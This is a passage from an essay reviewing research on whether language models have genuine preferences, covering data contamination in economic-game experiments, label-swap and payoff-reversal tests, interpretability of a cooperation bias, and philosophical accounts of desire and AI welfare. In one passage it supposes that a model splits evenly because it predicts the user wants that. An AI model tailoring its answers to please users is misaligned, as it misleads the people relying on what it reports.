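Researchers have also tested for contamination by asking models whether they recognize an experiment. The best-known dispute about this began when Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, reported that groups of models develop conventions without anyone organizing them. They created populations of 24 copies of a model and repeatedly paired them at random. Both members of a pair picked a letter from a list of ten, and they gained points if their letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each copy saw only its own last five interactions, and the prompt did not mention a larger group. Each population still came to agree on one letter.

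Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have known how such games turn out. They showed the instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a successful match, and how the game would end. Most models recognized a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge on one option. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the results would look the same whether the models had developed a convention or were reproducing what they had read about one.

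The test shows that the models had relevant knowledge, but not that they used it while playing. The first question prompts a model to search for a theory it might not have thought of otherwise. A model can answer the second without knowing any published findings, since the prompt gives the payoffs. If a match earns 100 points and a mismatch loses 50, repeating a letter that has just worked is sensible.

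Models often recognize the experiments they are given. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave five models the instructions from 34 published simulations of social behaviour and asked what each experiment was about. The models were right 47.6% of the time. Zhou and colleagues worry that a model that recognizes an experiment will act to match the result it expects, as human participants sometimes do. But when Bin Tareaf asked models to name the games they were playing, their success did not predict how they behaved. Recognition is a reason to check for contamination, but it doesn't show how much contamination affected the choices.

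#### The reply about conventions

The same three researchers answered Barrie and Törnberg in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They asked models whether the opponent was a single player or a whole population, and the models always said a single player. Most of the literature on the naming game is about populations, so a model drawing on it should have assumed a population. The researchers also point out that always repeating the first successful letter would prevent general agreement, because different pairs would settle on different letters.

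Their best argument comes from an experiment in which some copies always picked a rival letter. A large enough minority overturned the established convention, although a player following the rule "keep the winning letter" would have stayed with it. In Bin Tareaf's version, two of the seven models with a measurable tipping point switched when the minority reached 20%, and five needed 30% or more. None switched in the 21–25% range known from human groups, which counts against the objection that the models were repeating that published finding too.

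The literature doesn't specify which letter should win, either. According to the supplement to the 2024 preprint of *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, M beat Q, X beat Y, and Alice beat Bob in all 40 runs of each pairing, while F beat J in only 24. These results look more like leanings towards particular names than memories of an experiment. Similarly, Bin Tareaf found that when every copy saw ten names in the same order, six models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the benchmark could detect one. Giving each copy its own order slowed five of them to between 75 and 129 interactions, but they still agreed on the same name.

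The defence is therefore fairly strong for games with interchangeable options. It is much weaker for games used to measure fairness, as Flint Ashery and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. When they informally asked models about the ultimatum game in early 2024, most gave existing literature as the basis for their choices. These explanations may be wrong, but the ultimatum game has a well-known human answer that a model could repeat.

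### From "Cooperate" to "Circle"

Some choices depend more on the words attached to the options than on the payoffs. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open-weight models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The payoffs matched the version described earlier, but in points instead of dollars. The prompt told the model to maximize its own total payoff and answer with a single word. It also stated the game's Nash equilibrium, which is mutual defection, where neither player can gain by changing only their own move.

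The three larger models cooperated in every round, while the smallest, Llama 3 8B, cooperated in only 2%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat full cooperation as a failure to play the equilibrium. It need not be a mistake in a repeated game, since two players who always cooperate earn 3 points each per round, or 150 in total, and two who always defect earn only 50. To find out what the cooperation depended on, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos disguised the game step by step:

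1. They used the game's name and stated the equilibrium.
2. They removed the statement about the equilibrium.
3. They presented the game as a neutral task without its name.
4. They doubled every payoff and added 1, which leaves the equilibrium unchanged.
5. They replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square".

The table gives the average share of rounds in which the first player cooperated:

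| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No stated equilibrium | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| No name | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New payoffs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Circle and Square | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

Only the new labels changed the larger models' choices much. If these models had been pursuing the gains from mutual cooperation, they should have chosen "Circle" as often as "Cooperate". An economist could easily have fitted a utility function with a strong taste for cooperation to their choices under the original labels, but it would have failed to predict their choices once the options were renamed.

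This is good evidence that the words influenced the choice, but weaker evidence that the models were repeating published findings. "Cooperate" is a favourable word in ordinary English, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that the models learned a general bias towards cooperation from human writing. The larger models may also have been willing to cooperate but unable to tell which shape stood for cooperation. Asking them which option is better for both players would help test this. Llama 3 8B's choices fit the contamination view better. It nearly always defected when the prompt named the game, but cooperated 51% of the time on average when the name was removed and the payoffs stayed the same.

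Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 games with random payoffs, all using the labels Circle and Square. Six were social dilemmas, in which both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. None of the three larger models cooperated in more than 39% of rounds in any of the six. Comparing these rates with those in the named game is not quite fair, because cooperation sometimes gained the players less. In one of the new dilemmas, it raised their payoffs only from 5 and 6 to 6 and 7, and people also cooperate less when they have less to gain. Oddly, Llama 3 8B cooperated in 95% of rounds in that dilemma and in almost none in four of the others. The label swap is the cleaner experiment because it didn't change the payoffs.

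#### Measurements inside the network

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used a method called the *logit lens*, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into answer probabilities, as if that layer were the last. They applied it to prompts in which both players had defected in every previous round. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the lens gave "Defect" the higher probability up to layer 23. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95% at layer 30 and fell to 39% at the final layer. The same late rise appeared in all four versions of the game that used the original words, but not when the choices were called "Circle" and "Square".

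Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B also had a late rise, but ended with higher probabilities of cooperation, at 82% and 59%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that the size of the final drop matches how much each model cooperates when it reasons before answering, but their own results contradict this. Llama 3 70B ended with the highest probability of cooperation but almost always defected when it reasoned first. The late rise may help explain the one-word answers, but it doesn't predict what a model will do when it reasons first.

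They also found a direction in Llama 3 8B's internal activity that controlled the answer. Setting the activity along this direction to different values in layer 22 moved the probability of cooperation smoothly from 0% to about 93%. When they repeated the search with new prompts, they got a nearly unrelated direction, and setting the activity along it in the same way had little effect. The first direction clearly influences the choice, but the method can't be relied on to find it again.

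The late rise was even stronger in the pretrained version of Llama 3 8B, and there it never dropped back. In this model, at least, the tendency to cooperate was present before post-training introduced the Assistant, and post-training weakened it.

### When the published answer stops paying

A more demanding test changes the payoffs so that memory and self-interest recommend different moves. Bin Tareaf's benchmark, called SILICA, did this with four versions of each game. C0 is the standard game. C1 has a new cover story and new labels but the same payoffs. C2 changes the presentation and also shifts the numbers. C3 changes the payoffs so that the familiar human behaviour is no longer profitable:

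| Game | Familiar human behaviour | Payoffs in C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation declines, with more defection in the last round | Cooperating pays more whatever the other player does |
| Ultimatum game | Responders reject offers below about a third | A responder who rejects gets 40 of the 100 points |
| Naming game | Groups agree on one name | Players earn points for choosing different names |
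| 11–20 game | People most often ask for 17 | The bonus goes to a player who asks for more than the other |

Bin Tareaf then calculated the percentage of each model's decisions that were right under the new payoffs. A model that was right at least 70% of the time counts as following the payoffs, one that was right 30% of the time or less counts as following the script, and any model in between counts as mixed.

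In the ultimatum game, the test works only for offers between about 30 and 40 points. Someone following the human pattern accepts these, while someone who wants points rejects them and takes 40 points instead. Both would reject lower offers and accept higher ones. At first, the models themselves made the offers, and seven of the nine models never received one in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each.

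With these offers, the percentage rule has a flaw. A model that rejects everything is right about the six offers below 40, and an offer of exactly 40 pays the same either way. It therefore scores 67% or 78%, depending on how one counts the tie, and the higher score would class it as following the payoffs. Bin Tareaf recognized the problem and reported each model's *threshold* instead, the point at which it switches from rejecting to accepting. The twelve models divided as follows when rejection began to pay 40 points:

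| Change in threshold | Models |
|---|---|
| Moved to the most profitable point | R1-Distill |
| Moved part of the way | Qwen3 14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5 7B (33 to 40) |
| Moved the wrong way | Qwen2.5 14B (33 to 10), Mistral 7B (50 to 45) |
| Appeared for the first time | Qwen3 32B (at 30) |
| Did not move | Qwen3 4B, Qwen1.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B |
| No threshold with the new payoffs | Qwen3 8B, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 8B |

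R1-Distill, the only model in the group that its developers had trained to reason at length, rejected offers of 37 points or less over 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3 8B accepted everything, even 10 points when it could have had 40. Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 rejected nearly every offer in the standard game, where rejection pays nothing.

A few of these classifications are debatable. If the threshold is the highest offer that a model still rejects, as Bin Tareaf's description of Qwen3 32B implies, then Qwen2.5 7B loses nothing with its new threshold of 40. Mistral's threshold moved down when it should have moved up, but it ended closer to the profitable point than it started.

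#### A remembered boundary or a dislike of being ahead

Bin Tareaf calls Qwen3 32B the clearest case of a memorized boundary because it rejected 30 and accepted 33, close to the human threshold of about a third. But a Fehr–Schmidt utility function can produce the same choices. Suppose a rejection still leaves the proposer with nothing, and the responder doesn't mind having less than the proposer but dislikes having more, with a β of 0.2. Rejecting an offer to take the 40 points then puts the responder 40 ahead, so a rejection is worth 40 − 0.2 × 40, or 32, and the responder rejects 30 and accepts 33. In the standard game, the same responder accepts any positive offer, which would explain why Qwen3 32B had no threshold there.

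Another version of the game, in which a rejection pays the responder 60 points, could separate the two explanations. A model repeating a remembered boundary would still reject offers below about 30. The responder with a β of 0.2 would value a rejection at 48 and turn down any offer it valued less.

Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma provides better evidence of a script in the same model. In the C3 version, cooperation is the more profitable move in every round. Qwen3 32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. In the standard game, players have a reason to defect at the end because the other player can no longer retaliate. That reason doesn't apply when defecting earns fewer points than cooperating. Three of the ten models for which Bin Tareaf reports this comparison showed some last-round defection of this kind.

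The naming game also gives reason to doubt that the choices show what the players want. Players still tended to converge on the same name after the payoffs changed to reward different names. Bin Tareaf counts this as a sign that the finding is robust, but players who wanted points should have stopped agreeing, because picking names at random would have earned them far more.

All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not apply to the best current models. R1-Distill's success suggests that reasoning helps models respond to new payoffs, but one model that completed only part of the benchmark is not enough to establish that.

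### How well the remedies work

Relabelling takes little effort and can reveal a lot, as the change from "Cooperate" to "Circle" shows. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a game prevents recognition, because a model can still identify the game from its structure. Researchers should also measure how much a model's answers vary with changes that shouldn't matter. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3 14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. If a drop that large had followed a change of labels, researchers could easily have attributed it to the loss of a familiar word.

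*New games* make it harder to recall an answer. Barrie and Törnberg see a difficulty for researchers who use models to simulate people, because an invented game must also capture human behaviour correctly. Researchers studying the model's own preferences don't have this problem. They only need a choice that a fair-minded player and a selfish player would make differently, and a program can generate thousands of these with new payoffs. However, a model may fail a new game because it is confused, so comprehension questions are even more important than in a classic game. Qwen2.5 72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% of the 48 random games, and Llama 3 70B did so in none.

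*Reversed payoffs* work better than either when the experimenter wants to detect a script, because a player that follows the script now earns less. They are less useful for detecting a preference if the experimenter tells the model to maximize its points, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did, because a model that follows the new payoffs may be following that instruction.

Researchers could test the effect of the literature directly if they knew what a model was trained on. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models, so anyone can search it for dictator games. Finding them would not establish that they caused OLMo 2's even splits. That would require training two otherwise identical networks, one with the relevant papers and one without, and comparing their choices. The same method could test whether reports about earlier models influence later ones. Changing the labels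 or payoffs cannot isolate that influence. Training the two networks would be expensive for a large model but practical for a small one.

### When a learned preference is still a preference

One defence of a model's learned preferences is that people also learn their preferences, and these still count as theirs. This defence also applies to generosity learned from published studies. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students reached equilibrium outcomes in coordination games more often than other people, and call this a human form of data leakage.

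Whether the defence succeeds depends on what the student learned. Suppose two students read in the same textbook that defecting pays in the prisoner's dilemma, and their lecturer then changes the payoffs so that cooperating always pays more. One student notices and cooperates, while the other defects because that is the usual answer to the prisoner's dilemma. Only the first student's choice is evidence of wanting the money. R1-Distill behaved like the first student in the ultimatum game, while Qwen3 32B's last-round defections were more like the second student's answer.

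A learned preference for fairness should pass a similar test. Suppose a model has to divide eight tokens, each worth 3 dollars to itself and 1 dollar to the other player. A model that wants equal outcomes should keep two tokens and give away six, so that both players get 6 dollars. One that has learned only that fair people split things in half will divide the tokens evenly, as the half-and-half program did with its budget, and get 12 dollars while the other player gets 4.

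The model should also adjust its choices when the experimenter reverses the token values, changes the labels or sets the game in an unpublished story. It may make some mistakes, as people do in unfamiliar games. But if its choices keep moving towards equal outcomes when the prompt never asks for equality, it has learned more than the usual answer to a dictator game.

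## The view that wanting takes more than choosing

Suppose a model passes these tests, and its choices move towards equal outcomes however the experimenter changes the token values, the labels and the story. Some economists would say the model prefers equality, because they think a preference is just a pattern of choices. Others think a preference is a state that helps cause the choices. If they are right, a model with quite different wants, or none, could make the same choices.

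### Behaviourists and mentalists

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended the first position in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argued that economic models are about choices and assume nothing about the brain, so findings about the brain can't refute them. Philosophers call this position *behaviourism*. Beck (2024) explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that behaviourism concerns only the technical use of "preference" in economics. In everyday conversation, a behaviourist can still say they prefer red wine and mean something about their state of mind.

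*Mentalists* think that preferences in economics are states of mind too. Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a "total subjective comparative evaluation", a ranking based on everything the chooser considers relevant. Franz Dietrich and Christian List count any state that plays the right role in causing choices as a preference, whatever it is made of. On their view, a neural network could have preferences without resembling a brain.

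One of the mentalists' objections is that economists use preferences to explain choices. If preferring the even split is the same as choosing it, "the model chose the even split because it preferred it" explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that a preference can explain choices without causing them, by bringing many of them under a single pattern.

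Beck thinks this leaves something out, and gives the example of a person who drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before important meetings. An economist who watched only on ordinary days would assign coffee the higher utility. That would summarize the observed choices correctly but be wrong about what produces them, because the real mechanism responds to meetings. Similarly, the risk aversion that Buchanan and Foster measured in Llama 3.1 8B with full sentences was a fair summary of the model's choices in that format, but it did not carry over to compact lists.

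A behaviourist can answer that the economist only needed more data, and more data may be enough for forecasting. But *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices, because no choice procedure can reveal everything in the theory.

### What the chooser takes the options to be

The other main objection to behaviourism is that choices also depend on beliefs. In an example Beck discusses, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. An economist who concluded that Sam prefers wasabi would make bad predictions about what Sam will eat next.

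Beliefs also affect whether choices are consistent, as Amartya Sen showed in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A polite dinner guest takes nothing when the fruit basket holds one apple, but takes an apple when it holds two. These choices are inconsistent if the options are "an apple" and "nothing", but not if the guest sees the single apple as "the last apple", which it would be rude to take. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking beyond them, for instance at what the chooser is trying to do.

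The same problem arises when researchers reword a game and count any change in the answer as an inconsistency, because they assume the model recognized the two versions as equivalent. That assumption is reasonable for GPT-3.5, which understood the reversed prices, but less so for the models that stopped cooperating when researchers renamed "Cooperate" to "Circle".

Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) accepts that economists need to know what a chooser believes, but only to describe the options. According to Beck, Thoma requires the description to fit the chooser's beliefs about the options and to include any perceived feature that would change the choice. The guest's options therefore include "the last apple", and the economist can still treat the preference as a pattern of choices.

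Beck objects that Thoma doesn't explain why such features belong in the description. The obvious reason is that the chooser cares about them, so an economist who includes them has used information about the chooser's motives without calling it that.

Changing the order of two portfolios can change which one a language model chooses, and this need not reflect a belief about the portfolios or a concern for order. An economist could make the model's choices look more consistent by treating "listed first" as part of the option, but only by assuming that the model prefers options listed first. An economist who wants to know the model's attitude to risk should instead treat the order effect as an error.

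### Three explanations for an offer of half

Suppose a model playing the ultimatum game offers 5 of its 10 dollars. At least three combinations of belief and desire would lead to this offer.

The model may want equal shares. With a Fehr–Schmidt β of 0.6, an even split is worth 5 to the proposer, while keeping 6 and giving 4 is worth 6 − 0.6 × 2, or 4.8. The model would therefore offer 5 even if it were sure the responder would accept 4.

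Or a model that offers 5 of its 10 dollars may want only money and fear a refusal. Suppose it believes that the responder will certainly accept 5, has an 80% chance of accepting 4, has at most a 50% chance of accepting 1, 2 or 3, and will certainly refuse 0. It then expects to earn 5 dollars by offering 5, 4.80 by offering 4, and at most 4.50 by offering less. If it raised its estimate for an offer of 4 to 90%, it would expect to earn 5.40 from that offer and would switch to it, with no change in what it wants.

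Or the model may believe that there is no money. Every offer is then worth the same to it, and "5" might just be the usual answer to a question about sharing. One more observation can separate each pair of explanations:

| Explanations | What the experimenter changes | What each predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness or fear of refusal | The responder can no longer refuse | A fair player still gives 5, and a selfish one gives nothing |
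| Fear of refusal or no money | The proposer learns that the responder will accept 2 or more | A selfish player offers 2, and one who believes there is no money has no reason to change |
| Fairness or no money | In a dictator game, keeping 9 dollars also earns a small reward that the model values and believes is real | A fair player turns down a small enough reward, and one who believes there is no money takes it |

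The first change is to compare the ultimatum and dictator games, as Polachek and colleagues did to separate generosity from caution. This comparison can't separate fairness from disbelief, because a model that types "5" out of habit may do so in both games.

The second test is better at ruling out a desire for money than at confirming one. If the model keeps offering 5 after learning that 2 would be enough, it probably wasn't trying to earn the most money. If it switches to 2, it may want money, or it may have worked out what a player who wanted money would do, as a student does in an exam.

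The third test offers a small reward for switching from the even split to an uneven one. An indifferent chooser has no reason to turn down even a tiny gain. The fair player with a β of 0.6 values the even split at 5, and values keeping 9 dollars and giving 1 at 9 − 0.6 × 8, or 4.2, so this player should still choose the even split if the reward is worth less than 0.8. The test is difficult to run because finding a reward that the model values requires a separate experiment.

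A model could also care about fairness but believe that there is no money. It would then take the reward, because the uneven split would hurt nobody, and the game would not show its preference for fairness. To detect that preference, the experimenter would need stakes that the model has reason to believe are real, such as computing time to divide between two users' jobs.

### Why more behaviour is not enough

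All three tests assume that the model chooses whatever it expects to serve its desires best. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined what happens without such an assumption in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They divided the explanation of behaviour into a *reward function* R, which gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it, and a *planner* p, which turns those numbers into actions. The behaviour π is what the planner does with the reward function:

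π = p(R)

An observer sees only π, and many pairs of p and R produce the same π. Suppose a model always picks the more even of two divisions, such as 5–5 over 9–1. Any of these pairs would do:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Picks the division with the highest reward | Higher when the shares are closer |
| Picks the division with the lowest reward | Higher when the shares are further apart |
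| Picks the more even division and ignores the reward | Anything at all, such as the model's own money |

According to the second row, the model wants inequality but always chooses the option with the least of it. More games of this kind can't rule that out, because all three pairs predict the same choice from every menu.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the problem can't be solved by choosing the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well, as scientists often do. Reversing both the planner and the reward function barely lengthens the description, so the second row is about as simple as the first. The planner in the third row only has to contain the behaviour. A realistic account of a person is likely to be more complicated than either, because it must also distinguish what the person wanted from their mistakes.

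The choices fit perfectly with the idea that a model loves inequality and always fails to get it. Nobody seriously believes this, but the reason for dismissing it is an assumption about how agents plan. The planner that ignores the reward is a more realistic worry. The program that spends half its budget on each good works this way, and its choices pass every GARP test. The job-search experiment had a milder form of the same problem, because it could not separate impatience from bad planning.

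#### Assumptions that restore the inference

Economists usually assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Cook and colleagues built this assumption into their formulas, as did Buchanan and Foster, by making the probability of choosing an option rise with its value. The assumption rules out the model that loves inequality. It also rules out a chooser that wants money for itself but always picks the even split, because that chooser would often pick the worse option by its own standards.

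Researchers also need to assume that the model understands the rules and believes what the prompt tells it. They can check understanding with comprehension questions, but correct answers are weaker evidence of belief, since a model can work out the payoffs of a game it thinks is imaginary. Researchers comparing two games must also assume that the model plans in the same way in both. Otherwise, a difference in its choices could come from a difference in planning.

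Knowing one preference in advance would also help. All twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models chose portfolios with more return and less risk over ones with less return and more risk. If we assume that the models were trying to invest well, this is evidence that they can follow an investment goal. Their choices in harder cases are then better evidence of how they trade return against risk.

People routinely make such assumptions about one another because they know from experience what others tend to want and which mistakes they tend to make. Researchers know much less about language models, and some of what they know is discouraging. GPT-4, for example, offered less when the other player could refuse than when it couldn't, so assuming that it planned sensibly in both games would lead to strange conclusions about what it wants. Looking inside the network could show how it plans, but researchers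 would still have to decide which internal states count as wants.

### Desires that explain behaviour well

According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) judge such explanations by whether their predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and are easy to work out.

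The claim that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts very little, since we have no independent way to tell when the apple has this desire. If we know that a person wants coffee, we can predict much more. They will probably buy a cup, won't want more after drinking a lot, and may want coffee again tomorrow.

Lederman and Mahowald don't require explanations in terms of beliefs and desires to be perfectly accurate. People have desires even though those desires don't explain their shivers or slips of the tongue. A full account of a language model's answer in terms of its internal numbers would be more accurate than one in terms of beliefs and desires, but far harder to use. They suggest that interpretationists may therefore already have a case for attributing beliefs and desires to language models.

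They also consider the rival view that models are more like libraries, which pass on what people wrote. One problem for this view is that models can introduce new names for things, which on standard theories requires an intention. But a model could intend to use a name in a certain way without having any desires about money.

For an interpretationist, game choices are direct evidence of a desire as long as the desire predicts more than simpler explanations do. The hypothesis that OLMo 2 wants equal shares predicted its answers in the dictator game, but not in the landlord story. The hypothesis that GPT-3.5 splits the points in proportion to the numbers predicted its purchases about as well as any set of tastes did, and was easier to apply. The hypothesis that R1-Distill wanted points predicted in advance how it would answer after the payoffs changed, which is the kind of result an interpretationist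 should look for.

Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, so they don't need to establish what a model believes before asking what it wants. They look for the combination that best explains its behaviour as a whole, including what it does outside the game. Donald Davidson, one of the view's founders, held that an interpreter must treat a speaker as largely rational and mostly right about the world. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this kind of assumption is necessary. For Davidson, being largely rational and mostly right is part of having beliefs and desires, so the assumption needs no separate evidence from inside the chooser.

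Critics of interpretationism see this as a weakness. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that held a sensible conversation only by looking up stored replies. If behaviour were all that mattered, the machine would have a mind. Lederman and Mahowald can exclude ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, because the hypothesis that it uses a lookup table correctly predicts its mistakes. They would find it harder to exclude a table large enough to make no mistakes.

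### Representations and a readiness to act

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider interpretationism and a stricter view, on which beliefs and desires also need internal representations that play the right part in producing behaviour. They think language models clearly represent the world. One example is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing the rules or a board. Probes could read the state of each square from its internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%.

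Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have stable enough dispositions to act. Representations alone can't amount to desires, since a map represents a city but has no desires. The evidence they discuss includes a 2024 study of economic games by Mei and colleagues. In the ultimatum game, ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had already played as the responder, and ChatGPT-4 tended to accept a smaller share if it had already been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that models can use game theory when dealing with other agents.

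A higher offer is weak evidence of desire. A player might raise its offer because it understands the responder's position, but a network might also raise it because the earlier conversation mentioned fairness or refusal. Longer tasks are better evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that split a goal into smaller ones, test their work and try again when a plan fails, which looks much more like pursuing a goal than typing one number does. They add that the goal usually comes from the user's prompt and that many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones.

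They regard instability as perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two replies. One is that each conversation may create a separate agent with its own desires. To find out what such an agent wants, an experimenter would have to ask for many choices within one conversation, because pooling separate runs would mix the choices of different agents. Those agents might still be alike, though. If Chen and colleagues' GPT-3.5 runs were separate agents, they had very similar tastes.

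Alternatively, a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may produce the different answers. The model would then split evenly because it predicts that the user wants to see an even split. An experimenter could test this by having some users say they admire hard bargaining and others say they admire generosity, while keeping the payoffs the same. If the offers matched what the users said they admired, "it wants equal shares" would be the wrong description, even if the model had split evenly whenever users expressed no opinion.

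For someone who thinks wanting requires representations, no number of game choices would be enough to show what a model wants. The games could show a stable disposition to divide money evenly, but researchers would also need to find an internal state that represents how good each division is and helps produce the choice. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) looks for such a state, which it calls an evaluative representation.

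### Butlin's richer account of desire

Robert Stalnaker defined wanting something as being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), by Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, applies this definition and several others to *language agents*, which are language models with added software for memory and for acting over time. Almost all the theories they consider suggest that such agents can have beliefs and desires.

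The philosopher Patrick Butlin disagrees. In a summary on PhilPeople, he starts from the doubt that language agents are agents at all, since they decide what to do by querying a language model. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, had already used reinforcement learning to separate agents from other systems, because it adjusts a system according to how useful its outputs are for reaching a goal. By this standard, many chat models are agents, and so are language agents that learn from their own results.

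But Butlin argues, according to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, that having desires takes more than being an agent. The slides illustrate this with the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he believes is off. He sees no point in doing so, and the habit has no connection with anything else he cares about. Stalnaker's definition implies that Radioman wants the radios on, but Butlin thinks a genuine desire requires more. A model that always splits money evenly might be like Radioman, disposed to split evenly without a genuine desire for fairness.

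Butlin adds two conditions. First, the agent must select its action by practical reasoning, a process that counts as having gone wrong when the action doesn't serve the goal. A network trained to predict text may or may not have learned to reason this way. Second, the agent must acquire and revise its desires through processes that tend to make them fit together, such as learning from a common reward signal or giving up a desire that keeps leading to frustration.

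The slides apply these conditions to Smallville, a simulated town with 25 language agents. One agent, given the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the others and coordinated the event. The agent's goals still fail Butlin's second condition, because the designers wrote them and the agent's periodic reflection changed only its memories. A chat model may come closer to meeting the conditions. Post-training scores all its answers with a common signal, which could make its tendencies fit together better than a list of goals in a text file.

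Games could provide some evidence about practical reasoning. If a model in the eight-token game adjusted its gift correctly whenever the token values changed, it would be choosing actions for their results. The experimenter could also let the model pay a token to learn how much money each player already had. A player who wanted equal outcomes would sometimes pay for this information, while one who only liked to say "half" would have no reason to.

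Games provide much less evidence about how a desire arose, since two models could make identical choices after different training. To find out, Butlin would need training records, or experiments that test whether the model revises its goals when they conflict. Most chat models couldn't keep such a revision after the conversation ended, unless they had some form of memory.

It isn't clear that desire needs the right kind of history. Someone who woke up after a brain injury with a craving for the sea would surely want to go there, whatever had caused the craving. The slides also include the question of whether Butlin's conditions are necessary for desire or only typical of human desires. The condition about practical reasoning seems easier to defend, because without it, a thermostat that turned on the heating would be hard to distinguish from someone who wanted to be warm.

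### Consciousness and welfare

None of these accounts makes consciousness a general requirement for desire. Lederman and Mahowald say this explicitly and point out that on many philosophical views, even spiders and fish have desires. But as *AI Wellbeing* notes, some versions of the view that desires are dispositions include a disposition to have conscious experiences, and on those versions, a game alone could not establish a desire.

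Even if a model has desires, satisfying them may not make its life go better. Hedonists think only pleasure and pain affect *welfare*, meaning how well someone's life goes for them. If they are right, and pleasure and pain have to be conscious, an unconscious model has no welfare, whatever it wants. On desire-satisfaction theories, getting what one wants is good in itself, so a model that really had desires could have welfare without being conscious. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin says that the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad is arguably sufficient for moral standing and may be necessary.

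Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a being need not be conscious for satisfying its desires to be good for it. According to the slides, they imagine a being that functions exactly like a person but has no experiences, then give it a single unchanging experience of a white field. The being is now conscious, but it is hard to see why this should make satisfying its desires good for it. Someone who believes that consciousness matters can reply that the white field is the wrong experience to add, because it has nothing to do with what the being wants.

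Many desire-satisfaction theorists also count only *genuine desires* toward welfare, which excludes compulsions like Radioman's. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* raises the possibility that genuine desires must be connected to conscious experience, even if other desires need not be. In that case, an unconscious model could want equal shares but be no worse off when the other player kept 9 of the 10 dollars.

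## Whether a measured preference predicts other behaviour

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, but most agree that it should affect more than one kind of behaviour. A person who wants equal shares may split a pot evenly in a dictator game, but will probably also dislike an unfair pay scale and might do some work to change it. If a model splits pots evenly because it has a similar desire, researchers should find signs of that desire outside the game.

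Whether a measured preference predicts other behaviour matters to almost everyone in the debate. If models are repeating published findings, their generosity should fade in situations that nobody has written about. If the generosity belongs to the Assistant character, it should appear wherever the model plays that character. A model that wants an outcome should work towards it as well as pick it from a list. Only economists who equate preferences with consistent choices would still call a ranking a preference if it predicted nothing else, and hardly anyone would find that ranking useful.

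Researchers have mostly studied this question with described outcomes instead of games. To measure an *elicited preference*, they repeatedly ask a model to choose between two outcomes or tasks and fit a ranking to its answers.

### Ranking states of the world

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions, each pair in both orders, and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. There are almost 125,000 possible pairs, so a program chose the ones likely to be most informative.

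Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a *Thurstonian* utility model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If both spreads are 1, an outcome whose average is higher by 1 wins about 76% of the time, and one whose average is higher by 3 wins about 98% of the time.

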